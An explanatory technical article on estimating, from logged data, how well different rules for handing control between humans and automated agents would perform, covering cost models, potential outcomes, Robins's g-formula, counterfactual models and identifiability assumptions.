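# Evaluating when to hand control between humans and machines from logged trajectories

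## What does a log of shared control record, and what does it leave out?

Many automated systems do part of a job and leave the rest to a person. A customer-service program handles routine requests and passes difficult ones to a clerk. A self-driving car under test carries an operator who can take the wheel. A written or unwritten rule determines who acts at each moment, and the system usually logs what happened.

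The people who run such a system often want to know whether a different rule would do better, such as one that has the program hand over sooner or one that halves the number of clerks in the shop. They could try the new rule for a few months, but a trial costs money, and on a road or in a hospital it can injure people. Researchers therefore try to estimate how one rule would perform from data recorded under another, which they call off-policy evaluation. This is difficult because either the human or the machine acted at each step, and the log records only what followed from that choice.

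### A refund in four steps

Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to handle refunds. The agent is a program that converses with customers and acts by calling software tools, and it can pass any step to a human clerk and take the task back afterwards. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents of this kind, contains a similar retail desk, where the agent reads and changes a database of orders through its tools. The desk's written policy, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy in a Complex Dynamic Environment?* (2025) reprints, requires the agent to get an explicit yes from the customer before it changes an order. It also tells the agent to transfer the customer to a human only when the request falls outside what the agent can do. One refund at the imaginary shop might leave this record:

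| Step | State | Controller | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A customer wants money back for a kettle; identity unknown | Machine | Asks for an email address and finds the account |
| 2 | Account found; the return period ended last week | Machine | Asks for a photograph of the fault |
| 3 | The photograph shows a cracked base | Human | Approves a refund as an exception |
| 4 | Refund approved, money not yet sent | Machine | Confirms the details and pays |

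Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, gave this kind of arrangement a formal shape. They had semi-autonomous driving in mind, but the pieces fit the refund desk just as well. At step $t$ the task is in a state $s_t$, which is everything about the situation that matters for what comes next. The switching rule $\pi$ looks at the state and at who acted last, and picks the controller $d_t$, human or machine:

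$$d_t = \pi_t(s_t, d_{t-1}).$$

The controller then picks an action $a_t$ with probability $p_{d_t}(a_t \mid s_t)$. The choice is probabilistic because a clerk or a language model may decide differently when shown the same photograph again. Finally, the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The trajectory $\tau$ is the whole recorded sequence of states, controllers and actions, together with the outcome.

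Each trajectory has a total cost, which Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues build from three parts:

$$c(\tau) = \sum_t \big[\, c_{\text{world}}(s_t, a_t) + c_{\text{control}}(d_t) + c_{\text{switch}}(d_{t-1}, d_t) \,\big].$$

The first term is the cost of the action's effects, the second is the cost of having that controller act, and the third is the cost of changing controllers, which is why the rule depends on who acted last. Suppose a clerk's step costs the shop 4 euros, each change of control costs 1, and a wrongly refused refund costs 20. If the clerk decided correctly, the kettle refund cost 6 euros, 4 for the clerk and 2 for the two changes. Had the machine kept step 3, the total would have been 0 if it granted the refund and 20 if it refused. Handing over was therefore worth it if the machine would wrongly refuse more than 30% of the time in that state, a percentage the log does not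 record.

Under this set-up the probability of a trajectory, given its starting point, is a product over steps:

$$P(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(d_t \mid s_t, d_{t-1})\; p_{d_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\pi(d_t \mid s_t, d_{t-1})$ is the probability that the rule picks controller $d_t$. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues use deterministic rules, so this probability is always 0 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) lets the rule pick the human with a probability between 0 and 1. This difference considerably affects what can be concluded from a log.

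The logging rule, $\pi_0$, was in force during recording, and the target rule, $\pi$, is the one we want to evaluate. Replacing $\pi_0$ with $\pi$ changes only the first factor in the product. The behavior of the clerk, the machine and the customers stays the same, so we may be able to learn about $\pi$ from data recorded under $\pi_0$.

This assumes that switching does not change how the controllers act, as Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues state in a footnote. Straitouri and colleagues doubt that this holds for humans. They argue that switching adds mental load, and that people may get worse in ways that are hard to predict from records of them working alone. Their method therefore trains in two stages, first on data from a human acting alone and then again while human and machine share control. A clerk who used to see a mix of requests and now sees only the angriest tenth may well decide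 differently, even on a photograph she has seen before.

### What working logs contain

Few working logs are as tidy as the table above. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Control can pass in both directions, since users can interrupt the agent and the agent can stop to ask them questions. Newer users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing the code.

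So the switching rule in such a log depends largely on what each user noticed and how patient that user was. Nobody wrote the rule down, so an evaluator has to estimate it. Anthropic had less information about agents that customers build on its programming interface. It could not reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it had single actions and no trajectories. It also could not see whether a person reviewed the result later, so a step with "machine" in the controller column may have involved a human.

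### Results that nobody saw

Statisticians describe absent results with potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced for experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended to other data. Take a task with a single step. Let $Y(H)$ be the outcome if the human acts and $Y(M)$ the outcome if the machine acts. Both are facts about the case before anyone takes control, and the switching rule settles which of them becomes visible. With $D = 1$ when the human acts and $D = 0$ when the machine does, the recorded outcome is

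$$Y = D \cdot Y(H) + (1 - D) \cdot Y(M).$$

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) applies this notation to systems that hand cases to a human. The effect of deferral on one case is $Y(H) - Y(M)$, but the log normally records only one of the two terms. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

The number of unseen results grows quickly with the number of steps. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) sets out the notation that medical statisticians use for treatments that doctors adjust as a patient's condition changes. Each full sequence of treatments has its own potential final outcome, and each partial sequence has its own potential intermediate states, such as the blood pressure a patient would have had in March if they had taken a different drug since January. The same notation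 covers shared control if controllers replace treatments. With two controllers, four steps give 16 possible sequences and twenty steps give more than a million, but the log of each task records the outcome of only one.

A switching rule also differs from a fixed sequence such as "machine, machine, human, machine" because each later choice depends on the history that the rule's own earlier choices would have produced. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about treatment rules. If the target rule would have brought in the clerk at step 2, its decision at step 3 depends on a conversation that never took place.

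### The missing action and the missing continuation

For any step the clerk handled, the log doesn't record what the machine would have done or how the task would have gone after that. An evaluator can sometimes work out the machine's action, but it is much harder to work out how the task would have continued.

To recover the machine's action at step 3, the shop restores the saved state (the conversation, the order record and the photograph), disconnects the tools so that no money moves, and queries the machine for its action. This requires the same version of the machine and a complete record of the input it would have received. A language model may also give a different answer each time, so the shop would need several queries to get a rough distribution of its answers rather than a single sample. Palomba and colleagues distinguish between cases where such queries are possible and cases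 where they are not. Running the model may be expensive or have side effects, and a system's owner may not want to show the model's answers to an outside auditor.

One could also ask the clerk about steps that the machine handled, but this would take the clerk's time. Palomba and colleagues assume in both of their scenarios that the human's answer exists only for the deferred cases. In practice, then, the machine's missing answers are often easier to fill in than the human's.

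An evaluator needs only the missing action if the task ends with that one action and the correct answer is known. Palomba and colleagues study tasks of this kind, such as deciding whether a post is hate speech, where comparing the model's label with the true one reveals the unseen outcome. In the refund case, querying the machine might show that it would have refused and offered a voucher, but not whether the customer would have accepted the voucher, argued until a clerk took over anyway, or disputed the charge with the bank.

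*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, the self-driving car company, simulated what would have happened if the human operator had not taken over. The logs lacked both the actions the car would have taken and other road users' responses to them. Waymo recovered the car's actions by rerunning the software version that was in the car at the time on the recorded sensor data. The other road users' responses were harder to recover. In one hypothetical example, the car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, and the operator judges that the pedestrian will not cross, takes over and resumes speed. In the rerun, the car slows much further. The vehicle behind keeps its recorded speed, since it had no reason to brake at the time, so the two overlap and the simulation registers a collision, even though a real driver would probably have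 braked.

Where such overlaps appeared, Waymo replaced the recorded movements with a model of how people react to avoid a crash. Fewer than 0.1% of takeovers led to a simulated contact, but simulated contacts make up 29 of the 47 in the published record. The other 18 actually happened. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive", and they had to cover only the few seconds after a takeover, whereas an agent's task can continue for dozens of steps.

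Language-model agents have the same problem. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, examined the common practice of scoring a rule for choosing between models by looking up each model's recorded answers. This is sound for single questions, which stay the same whichever model answers them, but an agent's action at one step determines what it sees at the next. When Gonuguntla replaced one model with another early in a software-repair task and let the run continue, on average only 3% to 8% of the remaining steps in the old log still matched what happened.

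The other controller's usual success rate may be a poor estimate of how it would have done if it had taken over partway through. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model take over programming tasks that a weaker one had begun, with the full record of the work so far. The stronger model did less well than when it handled whole tasks itself, recovering 47% of the quality gap between the two models in one model family and 36% in another. Both controllers were machines, so the figures do not carry over to clerks, but a clerk who inherits a muddled conversation is in a similar position.

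The remaining option is to actually run the continuation. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes how to do this for a software agent by restoring the exact environment the agent saw at that step and running it many times from there. This is possible in a test environment for code, but not when the continuation depends on a customer, a patient or a driver in the next lane.

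### Why the usual deferral data are easier

A large literature on "learning to defer" trains systems to choose between a model and a human expert, and most of it does not face these gaps. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, work with data in the form of triples $(x_i, y_i, m_i)$: a case, its true label, and the expert's answer. For a chest X-ray, that means the image, whether the patient had pneumonia, and what the radiologist said. The model's answer $h(x_i)$ is available by running the model. For a rule $r$ that equals 1 when the case goes to the expert, the error rate on $n$ cases is then simple arithmetic:

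$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\, \mathbb{1}\{h(x_i) \neq y_i\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x_i)=0\} + \mathbb{1}\{m_i \neq y_i\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x_i)=1\} \,\big].$$

This formula works for any rule, including one that nobody has used, because the data include both controllers' results for every case. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) likewise describes the framework as an offline problem in which the training set contains inputs, true labels and expert predictions.

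A running system rarely produces such a file. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the system is told only whether the chosen answer was right. If the system answers a case itself and is wrong, it receives neither the true label nor any expert's answer. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the true label arrives only for cases that went to a human, and only once the human has worked through the queue.

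Some outcomes can be observed only if a particular action is taken. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, mention rearrest, which can occur only if a court releases the prisoner, and evidence of child maltreatment, which may surface only if an agency opens an investigation. If the action is not taken, experts cannot supply the missing label afterwards. Decisions can also have longer-term effects. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, object that earlier methods ignore these effects and defer on each case separately.

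### Two success rates that mislead

Comparing the human's success rate with the machine's using only the log can be very misleading, even in a task with a single step.

Take 1,000 cases, half of them easy and half hard. The logging rule sends the human 20% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones. The machine succeeds on 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, and the human on 95% and 60%. The human is therefore better at both kinds. The log looks like this:

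| Controller | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases it handled | If it had handled all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 95 of 100 | 240 of 400 | 335 of 500 (67%) | 77.5% |
| Machine | 360 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 65% |

The machine leads by 13 points in the raw figures, but the human would actually do better by 12.5 points on average. The raw comparison is therefore off by 25.5 points and has the wrong sign. A manager who read only the fourth column might dismiss the clerks, and the success rate would then fall from 73.5% to 65%.

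This error arises because the human got most of the hard cases. Comparing the controllers on cases of the same difficulty removes it. The human leads by 5 points on easy cases and by 20 on hard ones, which averages to 12.5 because the two kinds are equally common. This correction is possible only because the log marks each case as easy or hard and each controller handled some of both. Without the difficulty labels, only the 67% and 80% would remain, with no sign that anything was wrong. The error can also make deferral look better than it is, for example when clerks step in mainly where they happen to know something that makes the case easy for them.

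In a task with several steps, the label is harder to interpret. A refund request may start out easy and become hard because the machine asked for the wrong photograph at step 2 and annoyed the customer. If the clerk takes over at step 3 and fails, the log records the failure as hers, even though the machine caused part of the difficulty.

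## What exactly is meant by the value of deferral?

Several different numbers could reasonably be called the value of deferral. In the example of 1,000 cases, the human would succeed 12.5 percentage points more often than the machine on average. The human's lead is 17 points on the 500 cases the human received, most of them hard, and would be 8 points on the 500 the machine received. The current rule succeeds 8.5 points more often than the machine would alone, but 4 points less often than the human would alone. Tasks with several steps allow still more definitions.

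### Comparing whole rules

The policy value of a switching rule $\pi$ is the expected total outcome if that rule runs from the start of every task:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Y].$$

The average runs over the trajectories that $\pi$ would produce with the same clerks, machine and customers. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues minimize an expected cost, so at the refund desk $Y = -c(\tau)$, and $V$ already includes the clerk's time and the changes of control. A manager who wants to replace the logging rule with a target rule needs the difference

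$$V(\pi) - V(\pi_0).$$

Many evaluations count only successes, and adding the costs can reverse their conclusions. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of when language models pass decisions to people, uses a simple cost model: a wrong decision that the model carries out costs $c_w$, and each escalation costs $c_\ell$ in labor. With only these two costs, escalating lowers the expected cost when the model's chance of error exceeds $c_\ell / c_w$. At the shop, that threshold is 4/20, or 20%. Adding the cost of the two changes of control raises it to the 30% from the kettle refund, and allowing for a clerk who is wrong 5% of the time raises it to 35%.

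### One step, and the steps after it

Often the question is narrower: should the clerk take this step? Let $Q_t^\pi(s, d)$ be the expected outcome from step $t$ onward if controller $d$ acts at step $t$ in state $s$ and rule $\pi$ picks the controllers after that. Here $s$ includes who acted last. The effect of deferring at that step is

$$\delta_t^\pi(s) = Q_t^\pi(s, H) - Q_t^\pi(s, M).$$

The superscript $\pi$ is easy to overlook, but the effect can change sign with it. Return to step 3 of the kettle refund, with the payment at step 4 still to come. Suppose the clerk grants exceptions more readily than the machine but explains them in free text. If the machine gets the task back, it often can't match her note to the written policy and blocks the payment. For customers who deserve the refund, the figures might be:

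| Step 3 | Step 4 | Refund wrongly fails | Expected cost in euros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | Machine | 60% | 12 |
| Human | Machine | 70% | 20 |
| Machine | Human | 45% | 14 |
| Human | Human | 5% | 10 |

Whether deferring step 3 is worthwhile depends on who will handle step 4. If the machine acts at step 4, deferring step 3 loses 8 euros. If the clerk acts at step 4, deferring it saves 4 euros. If the clerk gets step 4 with probability $q$, whoever took step 3, the expected saving in euros is $12q - 8$, which is positive when $q$ is above two thirds.

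Handing the task over for good is a different change again. Write $Q^H$ if the human takes every later step and $Q^M$ if the machine does. The effect is then

$$Q_t^{H}(s, H) - Q_t^{M}(s, M),$$

or 2 euros saved in the example. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) uses both kinds of handover to test language-model agents. In ALFWorld, a text simulator of household chores, an expert planner takes over until it finishes the task or the 20-step limit runs out. Another test inserts three steps from a known correct solution and then lets the agent resume. The benefit of "intervening" in one test is not comparable with the benefit in the other.

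Medical statisticians face the same issue in micro-randomized trials, where an app decides at random, often hundreds of times per participant, whether to send a prompt such as a suggestion to go for a walk. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, defines the long-term effect of one prompt by comparing two versions of the trial. Both follow the trial's random rule $D$ at every moment except $t$, when one sends the prompt and the other doesn't:

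$$\tau(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(D_{t \to 1}) - Y(D_{t \to 0})\,\big].$$

In one of Qian's examples, prompts in quick succession wear people out. Suppose each prompt adds $\beta$ to the outcome, each consecutive pair subtracts $\alpha$, and the app sends prompts with probability $p$. The effect of one prompt is then $\beta - 2\alpha p$, except at the start and end of the study. If $\beta = 3$ and $\alpha = 2$, a prompt has an effect of 2 in a trial that sends prompts a quarter of the time, and −0.6 in a trial with identical prompts and people that sends them 90% of the time.

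This dependence is useful because the sign of such an effect indicates whether to act more or less often in a given context than the trial did (*Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, 2026). A shop whose logging rule always gives step 4 to the machine would correctly learn not to defer step 3 alone, but it would not learn that handing over both steps saves money.

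One-step effects do add up to the difference between two rules if the evaluator combines the right ones. The performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states for policies in general, takes this form with two controllers:

$$V(\pi) - V(\pi_0) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi_0}\Big[\big(\pi_t(H \mid s_t) - \pi_{0,t}(H \mid s_t)\big)\, \delta_t^{\pi}(s_t)\Big].$$

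The states are the ones the old rule reaches, but each effect assumes that the new rule runs afterwards. For example, the old rule might leave both remaining steps to the machine, while the new rule gives both to the clerk. Bringing in the clerk at step 3 has an effect of +4, because the clerk also takes step 4. If the machine has taken step 3, bringing in the clerk at step 4 loses 2. The sum is 2, which matches the table. If the evaluator had assumed that the machine takes step 4 after the clerk takes step 3, the step 3 effect would have been −8 and the sum −10. A log recorded under the old rule contains the states needed for this calculation, but the steps recorded after them follow the old rule instead of the new one.

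Even a correctly measured effect of deferral doesn't show that the human made a better decision. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that suggests treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a clinician who can override it. Switching the AI's suggestion from treatment C to treatment E might save the patient only because E prompts the clinician to override it. In the paper's simulations, much of an action's effect often came from how the other agent responded. Similarly, a clerk's step may help mostly because of how the machine responds to it.

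### The effect on the deferred

People who already run a deferral system may want to know whether the cases they sent to a human benefited. In a task with one step, that is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(H) - Y(M) \mid D = 1\,\big],$$

the effect on the deferred. Palomba and colleagues estimate it by simple subtraction if they have the machine's answers on the deferred cases. Without those answers, a method called regression discontinuity gives the effect only for cases near the deferral threshold.

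When the answers are available, a simple identity links the effect to overall accuracy. If the system defers $n_1$ of $n$ cases,

$$\text{accuracy of the team} - \text{accuracy of the machine alone} = \frac{n_1}{n} \times \text{effect on the deferred}.$$

Both sides of the comparison use the same answer on the cases the machine keeps, so the whole gain comes from the deferred cases. If a system defers 10% of cases and overall accuracy rises by 2 points, the human improved accuracy on the deferred cases by 20 points. If each mistake costs 20 euros, that improvement saves 4 euros per deferred case, which covers the clerk's step but not the changes of control.

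For longer tasks, the identity still holds if we count tasks instead of steps. The gain over the machine alone is the share of tasks in which the rule ever deferred, times the average difference in those tasks. But calculating that difference requires the machine's whole continuation, not just its next answer.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferring systems on one synthetic and four real datasets, varying how many cases went to the human. For the most accurate system on cifar10h, a set of everyday photographs, sending every image to the human improved accuracy by about 2 points. Sending only the 10% that the system ranked as most in need of a human improved accuracy on those images by about 27 points. On hatespeech, a set of social media posts, the effect rose similarly, from 2 or 3 points to about 30. These systems were evidently good at picking out the cases where a human helps most.

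A larger effect on deferred cases doesn't mean a better system, however. On the hate-speech data, raising the share of cases deferred from 10% to 30% cut the effect from 30 points to 17, but the gain in overall accuracy grew from 3 points to 5. On chest X-rays, ASM had the largest effect of the seven systems at the 10% setting, 89 points, but the lowest team accuracy, 63%. Its machine was right only 51% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so the human had a lot of room to improve on it.

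The results on galaxyzoo, a set of galaxy images, are less clear. The human was worse than the machine overall, so deferring every image lost 10 points. For the top-ranked 10% of images, deferral gained an estimated 10 points or so, with a p-value of 0.036. But Palomba and colleagues ran 665 tests and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The p-value was far above the corrected threshold of 0.000075, and they conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimate rests on roughly 200 images and its p-value implies a 95% interval of about 1 to 19 points, so a substantial benefit remains possible.

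Their comparison of male and female X-ray patients has a similar weakness. With the best system deferring about 20% of cases, the effect was 26 points for men, which met the corrected significance threshold, and 14.5 points for women, which did not. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones. That claim requires a test of the difference between the groups, which they don't report. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 5 points for each group, so the 11.5-point gap would have a p-value of around 0.1, which is only weak evidence that the benefits differ.

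### What would have happened in this very task?

All the quantities so far are averages. After a bad outcome, people tend to ask about one task: would this customer have got her money back if the clerk had stepped in earlier? Triantafyllou and colleagues write the two kinds of question side by side. For an outcome $y$, the average effect of action $x$ compared with action $x^*$ is

$$P(y_x) - P(y_{x^*}),$$

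while the effect in a recorded trajectory $\tau$ is

$$P(y_x \mid \tau) - P(y \mid \tau).$$

The second formula accounts for everything that happened, including how the customer reacted, so it also reflects some of the luck in this task. Waymo attempted this kind of answer with its simulated collisions.

Working out what would have happened in a recorded episode under a different action requires a structural causal model, in which the next state is a fixed function of the state, the action and a chance term, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$. The analyst infers which values of $u_t$ fit the recorded events, changes the action, and reruns the function with those values. However, many different functions produce the same probabilities, and they can give different answers.

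Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show this with a small numerical example. Their numbers fit the shop if we imagine four ways a customer might react to a reply:

| Reaction | After the machine's reply | After the clerk's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up | 25% | 0% |
| Takes a voucher | 25% | 25% |
| Disputes the charge | 30% | 25% |
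| Buys a replacement | 20% | 50% |

The machine replied and the customer took a voucher. The percentages in the table don't determine what she would have done if the clerk had replied. One model of chance draws a number between 0 and 1 and lays the reactions end to end along that line, in the order of the table. Taking the voucher means that the number fell between 0.25 and 0.5. In the clerk's column that stretch belongs to "disputes the charge", so she would certainly have disputed it. A second model swaps the last two reactions in the order. The percentages stay the same, but the same stretch now belongs to "buys a replacement", so she would certainly have bought one. Neither logs nor a randomized trial can distinguish the two models.

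Oberst and Sontag therefore add an assumption, counterfactual stability: a different outcome can replace the observed one only if the change of action raised its probability by a larger factor. This excludes the dispute, which became less likely while the voucher stayed the same. Their Gumbel-max model satisfies the condition. It adds an independent random number $g_j$, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each outcome's probability $p_j$, and the highest total wins:

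$$Y = \arg\max_j \{\log p_j + g_j\}.$$

For this customer, the model gives a 77% chance that she would still have taken the voucher and a 23% chance that she would have bought a replacement. The model with the swapped order also satisfies counterfactual stability, but it gives a 100% chance that she would have bought a replacement. Counterfactual stability therefore narrows the possible answers but does not determine a single one.

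Oberst and Sontag prove that the single-task answers, averaged over all recorded trajectories, equal the policy value, provided the transition probabilities are right. Structural models that share those probabilities therefore give the same policy value but divide it differently among the tasks. They use the single-task answers to find cases worth a closer look. In a simulation of 1,000 sepsis patients, they hid blood sugar and diabetes from the learning algorithm and trained a treatment policy on the remaining data. Every estimate, including the counterfactual one, rated the new policy above the doctors' policy, although the new policy was actually worse. About 10% of the patients died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such record, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, an error that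 a doctor reading the chart could spot.

In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) calculate the range of answers across all structural models that satisfy counterfactual stability and a related condition, rather than choosing one model. In a small grid world where the target policy's true value was 333, the average range was 183 to 398 with 10,000 recorded paths and 241 to 389 with a million. It was still 249 to 387 when the transition probabilities were known exactly, so more data would hardly have narrowed it. Lally and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of actions that would have had to change for a task to end well. The Gumbel-max model often gave too low a number. In a log of shared control, this error could mean blaming a failure on one missed handover when preventing it would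 have taken two.

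## When can a log answer the question at all?

Averages over many tasks are easier to determine from a log than the outcome for one customer, but even a very long log can fail to determine them. Suppose we delete the difficulty labels from the earlier 1,000 cases, leaving only the raw success rates of 67% for the human and 80% for the machine. The same log could come from a world in which all cases are alike, a coin flip decides who gets each one, and those are the controllers' true success rates. Giving every case to the human rather than the machine would lower the success rate by 13 percentage points in that world but raise it by 12.5 in the original one. A million more cases would not show which world is the real one.

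In statistical terms, the policy value is not identifiable from such a log. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, object that most work on off-policy evaluation treats the calculation as separate from the process that generated the data. The usual formulas return a number in both worlds, so an evaluator has to write down how states, controllers and outcomes came about, and then work out whether that account determines the value. Six assumptions about the process are enough to determine the value of a switching rule.

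### Robins's formula

The formula behind most such analyses comes from James Robins, a physician who turned to statistics. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) traces his interest to workers' compensation cases, where he had to testify whether chemicals had probably caused a death. In the 1980s he solved the problem of feedback, where earlier treatment changes the measurements that guide later treatment. *gfoRmula* (Lin, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with HIV drugs. A patient's count of CD4 immune cells influences whether doctors start treatment and predicts survival, but earlier treatment changes the count. Ordinary regression can then misestimate the treatment's effect whether or not it includes the count.

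Shared control has the same feedback. Suppose a coin decides whether the machine or the clerk opens a refund conversation, and either of them may finish it. Half of the customers are angry after the machine's opening and a fifth after the clerk's. The logging rule then gives the clerk 80% of the angry customers and 20% of the calm ones. The refund succeeds at these rates, whoever opened:

| Customer | Machine finishes | Clerk finishes |
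| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | 90% | 95% |
| Angry | 40% | 60% |

If the clerk opened every conversation and the machine finished it, the true success rate would be 15 percentage points higher than if the machine did both. The raw log shows a gap of only 7 points, with success rates of 87% and 80%. Both rates are too high because the machine mostly finished conversations with calm customers. Comparing only customers in the same mood gives a gap of zero, because the clerk's opening helps by keeping customers calm and the comparison removes that effect.

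Robins's g-formula gets it right by following the task forward. Let $\bar s_t$ stand for all the states up to step $t$, each including the action just taken, and $\bar d_t$ for all the controllers. Then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\bar s_T,\, \bar d_T} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \bar s_T, \bar d_T] \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid \bar s_{t-1}, \bar d_{t-1})\; \pi(d_t \mid \bar s_t, \bar d_{t-1}).$$

The average outcomes and the probabilities $p$ come from the log, and $\pi$ comes from the target rule. The logging rule's probabilities no longer appear. If the clerk opens and the machine finishes, the result is $0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 80\%$. If the machine does both, it is $0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 65\%$. If the machine opens and the clerk takes over only for angry customers, it would be 75%.

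With two steps and a common starting point, the proof takes four lines. Write $Y(d_1, d_2)$ for the outcome if $d_1$ acts first and $d_2$ second:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[Y(d_1,d_2)] &= \mathbb{E}[Y(d_1,d_2) \mid D_1 = d_1] \\
&= \sum_s \mathbb{E}[Y(d_1,d_2) \mid D_1 = d_1, S_2 = s]\; P(S_2 = s \mid D_1 = d_1) \\
&= \sum_s \mathbb{E}[Y(d_1,d_2) \mid D_1 = d_1, S_2 = s, D_2 = d_2]\; P(S_2 = s \mid D_1 = d_1) \\
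&= \sum_s \mathbb{E}[Y \mid D_1 = d_1, S_2 = s, D_2 = d_2]\; P(S_2 = s \mid D_1 = d_1).
\end{aligned}$$

Lines one and three restrict the average to tasks where a particular controller acted. This is valid only if the choice of controller depended on nothing outside the record. Both lines also require overlap, since without it there may be no such tasks to average. Line two splits the average by state. Line four replaces a potential outcome with a recorded one, which requires consistency, so "the clerk" must mean the same thing in the log as it does under the target rule.

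Three more assumptions are easier to miss. Evaluators who write $Y(d_1, d_2)$ assume that only this task's controllers affect its outcome. Most evaluators must also shorten the history $\bar s_t$ to the current state $s_t$, which means assuming that the current state contains everything relevant. Those who apply last year's probabilities to next year assume that the controllers stay the same.

### Who took control, and why

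Tasks with the same record so far have to be comparable, whoever took the next step. For every sequence of controllers $\bar d$,

$$Y(\bar d) \perp D_t \mid \bar s_t, \bar d_{t-1},$$

where $\perp$ means statistical independence. Lin and colleagues call this exchangeability. Other authors speak of sequential ignorability or of no hidden confounding.

A handover triggered by a logged score meets the condition. Suppose the machine attaches a confidence score to each proposed reply, and the software calls a clerk whenever the score is below 0.6. If the score is in the log, nothing outside the log influenced who acted, even if the log omits the inputs that produced the score. But the log has to contain the score the software used at the time, and teams sometimes keep only the handover or recompute the scores later with a newer model. Randomized handovers also meet the condition. *On Estimation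 and Cross-validation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* (2021) notes that the condition holds by design if chance assigns the treatment at each decision point, even when the odds depend on the patient's recorded past.

When the human chooses to take over, the condition usually fails. A clerk watching the conversations may step in because she has just heard that a whole batch of kettles was faulty. She then resolves these cases easily, and an evaluator who doesn't know about the batch will attribute her success to skill. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe the same problem in medicine, where doctors choose treatments using signs of the patient's prospects that nobody wrote down. The average outcome of a treatment sequence is then not identifiable, though an evaluator may be able to bound it by assuming a limit on how much the missing information could have mattered.

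Unrecorded reasons for a choice don't bias the estimate if they are unrelated to the outcome. A clerk who takes whatever is on the screen when she comes back from lunch is choosing almost at random. In one of Robins's examples, rubber workers with sensitive eyes could choose a job without formaldehyde exposure when they were hired, and nobody recorded eye sensitivity. Sensitivity also made some of them quit, but it was otherwise unrelated to their survival, so the g-formula still gave the right survival rates.

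### Both controllers need a turn

The fixed threshold at 0.6 satisfies exchangeability perfectly and breaks overlap. The log contains no clerk's step with a score of 0.7, so it cannot support a target rule with a threshold of 0.8. The condition is that, for every history the target rule can reach,

$$\pi(d \mid \bar s_t, \bar d_{t-1}) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_0(d \mid \bar s_t, \bar d_{t-1}) > 0.$$

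Parbhoo and colleagues print this requirement with the two rules swapped. This must be a slip, because the swapped version would let the target rule do things that the log never shows. A softer threshold satisfies the requirement. If the software calls a clerk with probability 0.9 below the threshold and 0.1 above it, the log has some record of both controllers at every score. With a hard threshold, an evaluator can still compare cases just above and just below it, provided that average potential outcomes do not jump there, as Palomba and colleagues assume.

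Even without a written rule, overlap can fail because people consistently make the same decision in certain cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of defendants who are ineligible for release before trial, such as some of those charged with murder. Nobody sees whether they would have reoffended. Experts decide easy cases more uniformly, so overlap tends to fail in the cases where they are surest. At the refund desk, those cases might be all the requests that mention a lawyer.

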